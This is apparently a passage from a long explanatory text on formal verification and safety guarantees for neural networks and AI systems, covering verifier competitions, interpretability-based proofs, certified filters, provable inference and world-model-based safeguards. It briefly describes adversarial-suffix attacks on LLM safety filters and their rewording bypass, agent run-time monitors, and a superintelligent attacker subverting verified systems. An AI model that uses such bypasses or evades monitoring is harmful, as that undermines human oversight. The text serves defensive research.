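Each step of certified training calculates bounds on the output for a small region around every example, then reduces the worst loss those bounds allow. If the next layer gives the two identical neurons weights of *a* and −*a*, interval bounds on their weighted sum run from −*a* to *a*, although the true value is always 0. The extra width can raise the worst-case loss, so training shrinks *a*. Over many steps, this removes much of the cancellation that makes the bounds loose.

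Certified training also removes some of what the network needs to be accurate. By 2024, the best networks trained this way correctly classified about half the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly. For about a third of the images, verifiers could prove that the certified networks' answers would stay correct if every brightness value changed by up to 8 steps in 255. Certified training therefore gives developers proofs, but often about a network they would not want to use. Networks lose less accuracy when the region is smaller.

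### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how much in 2019. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. The winner then stays the same for every change to the image that is shorter than

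*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value falls below with probability *p*. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the brightness values, which run from 0 to 1.

If the robot's network answers "person" on all 1,000 noisy copies of an image, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.997. Since Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.37. An image in a common format has 150,528 brightness values. A change of length 1.37 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about 0.9 of a brightness step, which is too little to notice.

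The method works on a network of any size, provided there is enough computing power to run it a thousand times for each image. But the guarantee applies to the vote over those runs, so the robot has to use the vote and not a single run. The guarantee also holds only with the chosen level of confidence, and heavy noise can make the network miss a person.

### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on networks that researchers and companies submit. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The organisers ran them on 3,618 tasks involving 553 networks, with a time limit for each task. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The year before, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked only seven tools.

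α,β-CROWN won in both years. The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code. PyRAT, from a French public laboratory, came third. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple came ninth, ahead of four others. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds and gives up without splitting cases. This shows that basic methods already solve some of the tasks, though its rank also benefited from entering every benchmark when some of its rivals entered about half.

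The networks vary enormously in size:

| What the network does | Weights | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to prove that a small drone's controller is stable | 275 | 6 |
| Classifies sentences | about 4,000 | 30 |
| Helps aircraft to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifies images from a set called TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
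| Draws a road scene and estimates the distance to a vehicle | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| Classifies full-size photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The road-scene networks are large but have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into small boxes. VGGNet-16 has far more inputs, and its tasks allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together instead of only adding them up. The image transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. According to Kaulen and colleagues, these transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly. Their verification tasks allow each brightness value to change by one step in 255.

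Nobody knows the right answer to most of the competition's tasks in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers check whether the one that reports a violation has supplied a valid counterexample. If it hasn't, they accept that the property holds. A tool could therefore get points for a faulty proof if no rival found a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that properties hold after sampling and searching for the extremes of the output, but its author calls those answers unsound, which makes them much weaker than a certificate.

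Rounding also causes a problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round at every step. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the rules, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 they required a counterexample's input to meet its limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network.

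### The region that matters

Most image tasks in the competition concern small changes to particular images. A proof that the robot stops for every slight variation on one photograph of a worker doesn't cover a visitor in a grey coat, whose image lies far outside that range. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, criticises many defences for relying on such narrow threats when real changes come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. It also notes that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties usually can't be written as a formula.

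An aerospace company submitted networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. One property requires the prediction to move in the right direction as a reading changes, and another requires it to stay within a range under given conditions. In 2026 the competition also adopted a new specification language that can express properties comparing several runs of a network, or two different networks.

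The road-scene benchmark describes a more meaningful region by putting an image generator in front of the network under test. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier must then prove that the network's distance estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. A warehouse company could do the same with a generator that draws people in aisles, and prove that the robot stops for every person the generator can draw. But if the generator learned only from pictures of people in orange vests, the proof would not cover a visitor in a grey coat.

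### Proofs that start from an explanation

Standard verifiers use a network's weights but no explanation of how the network does its task. Such an explanation could shorten a proof by showing which inputs the network treats alike. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task called Max-of-K. They trained 151 tiny transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

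The most obvious proof is to run a model on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. To find a shorter one, the team worked out what the models do. Each has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to. For 5, 12, 40 and 41, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the model answers 41. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

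This explanation lets a program check only the sequences with at most three different numbers and use the results to bound the rest. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, such as the slight effect of order, the program assumes the worst value that the weights allow, so it does not rely on the explanation being true. The proof consists of a general argument that the number the program returns can never exceed the model's real accuracy, together with the record of the program's calculation.

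Gross and colleagues built 102 such strategies. The table gives the average results for some of them.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention pattern and the path around the head | 2 million | 61.0% |
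| Make the same simplifications with cruder bounds on the error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Checking at most three different numbers reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Across the strategies, shorter proofs relied on a more complete explanation of the model, and there was some evidence that they lost less accuracy when the explanation was more faithful. A compact proof is therefore a useful test of an explanation. Several circuits can reproduce a network's answers when the rest of the network is switched off, but a proof also has to account for the worst effect the omitted parts could have.

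### Small errors without a pattern

This strictness is also the main obstacle to scaling the method to larger networks. In the Max-of-K models, the main attention pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one. The rest is small and looks like noise, but because nobody can describe how its parts combine, a proof has to assume they combine in the most damaging way.

Suppose 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1 and the answer stays the same. But if all the terms have the wrong sign, the total is 1 and the answer changes. The proof fails unless it can rule out that case. The problem gets worse with each further layer, because the proof has to assume the worst case from the layer before. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors, and found that they can make a bound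 useless even when the actual noise is small. Sparse networks have fewer connections through which errors could build up, though sparsity alone wouldn't give the remaining errors any structure.

The method has worked on at least one other kind of task. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that work out the result of doing one rearrangement of five objects after another. There are 120 possible rearrangements. Earlier researchers had published two competing explanations of how such networks do this, and Wu and colleagues found a geometric structure that both had missed.

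To test their explanation, they wrote a program that builds an ideal network from it. The program calculates how far the right answer leads in the ideal network and how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must also give the right answer. In the ideal network, every pair of rearrangements produces the same scores in a different order, so calculating the lead once covers all 14,400 pairs.

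The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks the team trained. It ran three times as fast as trying every pair, but that speedup has no practical value with just 14,400 inputs. The team could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone, so the proof helped to settle a disagreement that other tests had left open.

### Estimates instead of proofs

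Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, want to give up the worst-case assumption. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For the 100 leftover terms, this means assuming their signs are random. The total then reaches 0.5 in only about one in 3.5 million cases, so the estimate is that the network is almost always right.

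Such an argument is defeasible, meaning new information can overturn it without revealing any mistake in the reasoning. If somebody notices that 60 of the terms always have the same sign, the chance of reaching 0.5 rises to nearly one half. A valid proof never needs revising in this way. Heuristic estimates could apply to far larger networks, but people who rely on them have to trust that nobody has overlooked an important connection.

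ARC hopes to use these estimates for failures too rare to find by testing. In a 2024 study, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models of up to four layers, given random text, would choose a particular unlikely word. The true rates were between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Methods that estimated the rate from the pattern of activations did better than plain sampling. But even in this simple setting, they did worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the word and then corrected for the bias this introduced.

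In 2025, ARC's researchers focused on a stricter standard, which requires an estimate made from the weights to be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. If a model is right 95% of the time, 10,000 samples usually give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, so an estimate made from the weights with the same computation has to be at least that accurate.

Eric Neyman also stated a conjecture that year about whether suitable explanations exist. In a random reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, one would expect about 2^*n* of the inputs ending in *n* zeros to produce outputs that also end in *n* zeros. If a circuit has no such inputs, that would be a very unlikely coincidence unless the circuit's structure explained it. Neyman conjectured that every circuit with no such inputs has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and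 that the program would reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, some networks may behave safely without there being any short explanation of why.

Progress on real networks has been slow. In early 2026, ARC released networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its researchers thought they more or less fully understood a network with 32 weights, but they still did not fully understand one with 432 after putting a lot of work into it.

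### What people have certified about language models

The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 weights. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only what the classifier does with those numbers. Nobody has proved that a full-size chatbot never gives harmful advice. Such a proof would have to handle far more weights, and it would also need a formal definition of harmful advice.

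Guarantees about complete language models usually come from a procedure around the model. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed such a procedure, called erase-and-check, to stop attackers from getting a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of meaningless text. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end, one of these versions is the original request, so the procedure catches every request that the filter would catch on its own. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was guaranteed to catch 92% of the harmful requests in their test despite any such addition, and it let 94% of harmless ones through. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker rewords the request.

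In 2025, Emde and colleagues published a guarantee that covers every possible prompt. Their method pairs the large model that writes the answers with a small model that is trained only on text about the permitted subject and is not given the user's prompt. The system releases an answer only if the large model's probability of writing it is at most *k* times the small model's. For a single attempt, the chance of releasing any particular answer is therefore at most *k* times the small model's probability. For example, if a tax-advice system's small model gives a certain recipe for explosives a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and *k* is 10¹⁰, no prompt can raise the chance of that recipe above 10⁻²⁰ per attempt.

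This result is unusually strong because it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. However, it applies to one exact text at a time, and a recipe can be worded in an enormous number of ways, whose probabilities add up. It also limits only the subject of an answer, so a wrong answer about tax may still get an ordinary probability from the small model.

### Proving which model answered

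A formal proof about a network covers one fixed set of weights, but someone using the network over the internet can't see which weights produced an answer. Cryptographers have worked on this separate problem, called provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Such proofs would reveal whether a company relaying requests between users and providers had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the answer.

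These proofs used to be impractically slow. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from FAR AI, reports that they historically took many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, but describes rapid progress over the past two years. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that earlier systems took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. They propose replacing the full proof with a check based on sampling, which takes less computation.

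Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, produces a full proof that each answer came from a particular model. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the proofs reveal nothing else about them. In tests reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), a single graphics processor produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. This took 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model. An ordinary computer can check a proof in about 17 seconds without access to the weights. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Because Claude helped to write the system, the team also proved its main security guarantees in Lean.

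Llama 4 Maverick is almost 3,000 times as large as VGGNet-16. Provable inference can handle it because each proof covers one completed calculation, whereas a verifier has to cover every input in a region. For the same reason, the proof provides no evidence that the answer is right. If the warehouse robot sent its images to a remote server, the server could return "no person" with a valid proof that the approved network had computed it, even though a visitor was standing in the aisle.

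The proof is more useful if someone has already verified a property of the approved network. For example, if a verifier has shown that the network's speed command never exceeds walking pace, a matching fingerprint shows that the commands the server sent stayed within that limit. Each check takes 17 seconds, so the company could use these checks to audit the robot's logs, but not to decide whether the robot should stop.

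## Guarantees about effects in the world

A robot can obey every speed command and still knock someone over because its brakes are worn or the person steps out of a side aisle. Proofs about code and networks relate inputs to outputs, so engineers also need a world model to prove anything about injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

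### What goes in and what comes out

The world model takes in the state of the surroundings and an action, and returns what could happen next. It can give probabilities for some events, such as a brake sticking. For others, such as which way a startled visitor will jump, no one can justify a particular probability. This is called Knightian uncertainty, and a model can handle it by allowing every possibility without assigning probabilities.

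The specification classifies each possible course of events as acceptable or unacceptable. It can also limit the probability of unacceptable ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set that limit by collective deliberation. The verifier takes the model, the specification and either the whole AI system or one action that the system proposes. It either returns a certificate that the specification holds in the model or fails to find one. If it fails, a cautious system has to treat the action as dangerous, even though the action may be safe.

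World models can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The world model consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The specification is that the Rust program behaves like the C program and lacks certain security faults.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

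| | Informal | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges go by intuition | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
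| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the chance of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier runs for a limited time but can calculate how much it has not covered. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

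### A checker that can apply the brakes

Suppose the warehouse company lets its robot share aisles with people, and requires only that the robot never be moving when it touches someone. A small program, the checker, examines each command from the neural network before the wheels receive it. It allows the command only if the robot could carry it out until the next check, then brake, and still stop before reaching anybody. In the simplest model, this is true if the nearest person is further away than

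*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *u*(*t* + *v*/*b*)

Here *v* is the robot's present speed or the speed the network asks for, whichever is higher. The delay before the brakes act, including the time until the next check, is *t*. The brakes slow the robot by at least *b*, and people move no faster than *u*. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last gives how far a person could walk towards it in that time. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the distances are:

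| Situation | Robot's speed | Braking | People's top speed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking pace | 1.4 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s | 4.5 m |
| Creeping | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s | 1.6 m |
| Wet floor | 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 2 m/s | 8.2 m |
| Somebody running | 1.4 m/s | 1 m/s² | 6 m/s | 10.9 m |

The proof starts with the robot at rest. Every command that passes the check leaves enough room to brake at the next one. If the next command fails the check, the checker uses that room to brake instead. So the robot is never moving when it touches someone, provided the model is right. The proof doesn't depend on the neural network, so the company can retrain the network every night without redoing the proof.

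The checker also doesn't need a definition of "person", because it can take distances from a laser scanner and treat anything that isn't on its map of the shelves as a person. This protects the visitor in the grey coat, but it also makes the robot stop when it doesn't have to, such as for an abandoned trolley. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a conservative specification, meaning one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The scanner can't see round corners, so the model has to assume that someone could be behind each one, and the robot has to pass every corner slowly.

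Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car adds a run-time monitor that checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. The warehouse robot could measure its deceleration each time it brakes. If this is below 1 m/s², the floor is wet or the brakes are worn, and a backup controller takes over that relies on weaker assumptions and guarantees less. A warehouse robot's backup can be to stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a power grid controller can't simply switch everything off, so their backups are much harder to design.

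Software agents can have checkers too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. It highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, where blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably make the agents complete the task safely. For example, an agent could cancel a customer's flight, and the checker could then block the replacement booking because the card details look wrong. The checker would have worked as intended, but the customer would have no flight. A guarantee about single actions is enough for the robot only because it can always brake, and braking leaves nothing half done.

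### Certificates for events that depend on chance

The braking proof rules out every collision in the model. Where chance is involved, a verifier may only be able to put an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, lists several kinds of certificate for this, including reach-avoid supermartingales.

Suppose the robot has drifted one step from the centre of an aisle, and the shelf is 11 steps from the centre. At each moment it drifts one step further out with probability 0.2, or moves one step back with probability 0.8. What is the chance that it hits the shelf before it gets back to the centre? One can answer this by giving each position *x* a danger score, *V*(*x*) = 4^(*x* − 11). The score is 1 at the shelf and a quarter as much at each step closer to the centre. From any position in between, the expected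 score after the next move is

0.2 × 4*V*(*x*) + 0.8 × *V*(*x*)/4 = *V*(*x*)

so on average the score never rises. If the chance of hitting the shelf were greater than the starting score, the average would have to rise, because every collision counts as 1. The chance is therefore at most *V*(1) = 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Checking this takes one line of arithmetic for each position, but finding a suitable score can be very hard for a system with many moving parts. Ammann therefore wants AI to search for the score, in some cases by training a neural network to supply it, and a small trusted program to check the result. Machine-written proofs about code would be handled the same way.

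Even with correct arithmetic, though, the certificate is only as good as the figure of 0.2. If a worn wheel raises that figure to 0.3, the chance of hitting the shelf becomes about one in 8,400. If the wheel drifts outwards half the time, the chance is one in 11.

### When the model is wrong

Harm that the specification forbids can happen in two ways. The model may hold and the system may violate the specification anyway, or the model may fail. The chance of harm is therefore at most the sum of two numbers:

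chance of a violation if the model holds + chance that the model doesn't hold

If a certificate puts the chance of failure at one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the total is 0.000001 + 0.01, or 1.0001%. Making the certificate's bound a thousand times smaller would lower the total only to 1.0000001%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the model, and further work by the verifier won't reduce that doubt.

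The 1% is an upper limit because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. If it led to one only once in a thousand times, the real risk would be about 11 in a million, but the proof can't establish that rate, so the company would need other evidence. The sum also omits any harm that the specification doesn't mention, such as a crate sliding off when the robot brakes hard.

For long periods, Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a robot that acts ten times a second, an ε of one in a million guarantees a probability of safety of about 96.5% over an hour, but only 75% over an eight-hour shift. Guaranteeing a risk of at most one in a million over the shift would need an ε of about 3.5 in a trillion. Real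 errors often come in clusters. For example, a wet patch makes the model wrong for as long as the robot is on it. When errors cluster, the risk may be much lower than the formula's upper bound.

By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about three million trials without an error to show that its model is wrong at most one time in a million. Testing the robot directly would take as many trials, but testing the model has some advantages. The results remain valid when the company retrains the network. Engineers can also split the model into separate claims, such as "a loaded robot slows by at least 1 m/s²", test each under far worse conditions than the warehouse will ever see, and then apply it with a safety margin. A run-time monitor that detects 99% of the model's failures early enough for the backup to work would reduce a 1% chance of failure to 0.01%.

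Even a good average can mislead, because the system doesn't meet situations at random. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a planner tends to choose actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model judges 990 of 1,000 routes correctly and wrongly predicts that the other ten are safe and unusually fast. A planner that looks for the fastest safe route will pick one of those ten every time, so the model will always be wrong about the chosen route even though it is 99% accurate.

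An attacker can also look for places where the model fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in the next row, and a proof that assumes perfect memory doesn't cover this. Engineers could respond by proving properties of the hardware too, starting from simple sensors and chips that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them.

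### Learning a model that a verifier can use

Engineers can write a braking model by hand, but a model of a whole busy warehouse would probably have to learn from data. Most learned world models aren't built for proofs. Some compress the surroundings into a list of numbers that only the network uses, and others generate video of what might happen next. Wang and colleagues note that a picture can look convincing despite physical errors. A model can also keep everything it needs for its task but discard information that matters for safety. For instance, a model that predicts delivery times may represent two aisles identically, although only one has a blind corner.

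*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent should learn its world model in a form that a verifier can analyse, and keep verifying as it learns. The agent maps its observations to states of a simplified model and chooses its actions based on those states. The verifier returns a certificate that shows whether the specification holds in the simplified model and gives an upper limit on how much that model differs from the real environment.

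Delgrange also uses the example of a warehouse delivery robot. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because no forklift passed the few times the robot was there. A verifier that tracks how much experience supports each part of the model would mark the route as uncertified, and the robot would stay out until it had learned more. This directly addresses the problem of the planner that picks the ten bad routes. It works only if the robot can detect where it has little experience, and Delgrange says that current estimates of model error often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that the data won't change.

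An older method, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves outcomes in all of them. It needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general settings. Recent work has extended its theorems to deep learning but hasn't produced practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

The specification is also a problem, because learning to satisfy rules with "always" and "eventually" is intractable in general. No finite amount of experience can show that something will never happen. Delgrange suggests a logic in which later events count for less, which agents can learn efficiently, but this weakens the guarantee. If each step counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, a collision after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, has less than one 20,000th of the weight of a collision now. A collision at the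 end of a warehouse shift would have almost no weight.

When a robot's surroundings change, Delgrange would have a language model write a new world model as a short program, which a standard verifier would check against the specification. If a pallet blocks a corridor, the language model revises the program, the verifier looks for counterexamples, and the robot tries the result and collects more data. Most of this is a research plan. The pieces exist, but nobody has yet combined them in a robot that works among people.

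### A proof and a real car

A 2020 experiment that Dalrymple and colleagues cite compared proofs about a controller with how the controller behaved in reality. Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues trained a dozen neural networks to steer a small racing car using readings from a laser scanner, then tried to verify the networks together with a model of the car and its track. The best tools of the time could handle about 40 laser beams, while a typical scanner has 1,081.

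The team also drove the real car. In surroundings similar to the model, the networks that did well in verification tended to drive safely, so the proofs were informative about the physical world. But the real scanner also produced patterns of faulty readings, which are the kind of detail a simplified model leaves out. Verification tools have improved since then, but the experiment still illustrates the sum above, because the proof reduced one term and the scanner's faults were part of the other.

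Bastani and colleagues did not have this problem when they proved a Pong-playing decision tree correct, because their equations for the ball were the rules of the game.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

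The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only output that comes with a guarantee. Ammann writes that the plan changed for two reasons. AI improved faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also seemed less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

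Work on the tools starts with theory. ARIA wants a common language for world models, specifications and certificates that can describe a digital controller, a chemical process and a random breakdown in the same model. Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory on which most databases are still based. Other teams are working on a system to store proofs that many AI agents write at once, which would accept a theorem only with a proof it could check. There is also work on ways for people to inspect the specifications and on how the public might decide which risks are acceptable.

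ARIA's list of theory projects includes one at Oxford on certifying AI agents, one at York on modelling and verifying systems that involve chance, and one at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for rules in temporal logic. Several others have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on the mathematics of safe learning. The projects' main joint product is supposed to be a dissertation-length definition of the common languages.

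The programme's first area of application is cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military project that used verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. The proofs took a great deal of labour, which Ammann expects AI to reduce. In Keystone, one of the newly funded projects, researchers including teams at Imperial College London and EPFL want to build software for running language models, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a fault in such software could leak one customer's queries to another who shares the same processor, or let an attacker shut the service down.

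Proving these properties is useful, but it falls far short of guaranteeing what an AI does to the world. Keystone could prove that a server delivers a model's answer to the right customer, but the answer could still be dangerous advice. The project had only recently started when the November 2026 paper described it. Ammann's plan does include a controller with a monitor and a backup, and a certificate for their combined behaviour, for uses such as energy grids and medical devices. In May 2026, this was still a goal to attempt as the tools matured.

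The June 2026 survey of formal-methods researchers by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving also concentrates on infrastructure. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes its question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the systems on which AI runs. This focus makes sense for much the same reason as ARIA's, since a processor has a published description of what each instruction should do and there is no comparable description for a warehouse full of people.

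### People, cells and what nobody can model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. Structural engineers use models to estimate the forces that a bridge can bear, but guaranteed safe AI would have to go far beyond such estimates, in settings much less predictable than a bridge.

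In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He says each gap between them is a substantial difficulty for formal methods. A proof usually closes only the gap between the specification and the implementation.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. No method can predict what every possible program will do, as people often object, but engineers can choose to run only programs they have proved things about. Likewise, nobody could prove much about a warehouse robot that runs through a crowd, so the company builds one that moves slowly near people and has strong brakes. Omohundro expects that much more powerful adversaries will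 soon make such designs necessary, and concedes that replacing today's technology could involve great hardship and loss of life.

This reply works well for machines, which their makers can redesign, but not for people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since a program that predicted people that well would itself be a general intelligence. They suggest allowing for every way that a person might behave instead of predicting what that person will do. The braking formula does this by assuming only a maximum speed for people. As the last row of its table shows, once the model allows for running, a robot moving at walking pace has to stay nearly 11 metres from everyone or slow down.

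The same approach fails for a chatbot. A robot can hurt someone only by touching her, and her speed limits how soon that can happen, but the harm from a chatbot's advice depends on what she believes and does afterwards. A model that allows every possible reaction must include a reader who responds to a harmless sentence by hurting someone, so the verifier could not certify any sentence. Excluding unlikely reactions would require an account of which reactions are likely, which nobody has.

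Biology raises a similar problem. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Dickson objects that this would require models of the human body far beyond anything that exists, though one commenter called his example a straw man. Whether a proof needs such models depends on what it is meant to show. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens. To prove that a machine refuses every DNA sequence on a list, engineers need to model the machine and the list, but not the human body.

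But the list contains only what is already known to be dangerous, so it could miss the new viruses that the terrorists' AI designs in the example. Proving that the machine never makes anything harmful would still require a model of the biology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. A stricter rule would allow the machine to make only sequences that an authorised reviewer has approved. This also avoids modelling the body, but the reviewer then has to judge which sequences are harmful.

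Dalrymple and colleagues have a bolder answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios, they argue, involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, and can choose one whose results are easy to predict, while a defender's model has to be right about every plan the AI might choose. The AI's own world model might also be as unreadable as the rest of its network, and it wouldn't exist until the dangerous AI did.

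Defenders can protect a system more reliably against attacks that must pass through something engineers can describe completely. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that a proof can rule out many ways of subverting a system without anyone having to foresee the particular method. A superintelligent attacker could send a verified program inputs that no human would think of, but the proof covers all inputs. The attacker would do better to persuade an employee to switch the program off, because the proof doesn't describe actions in the world.
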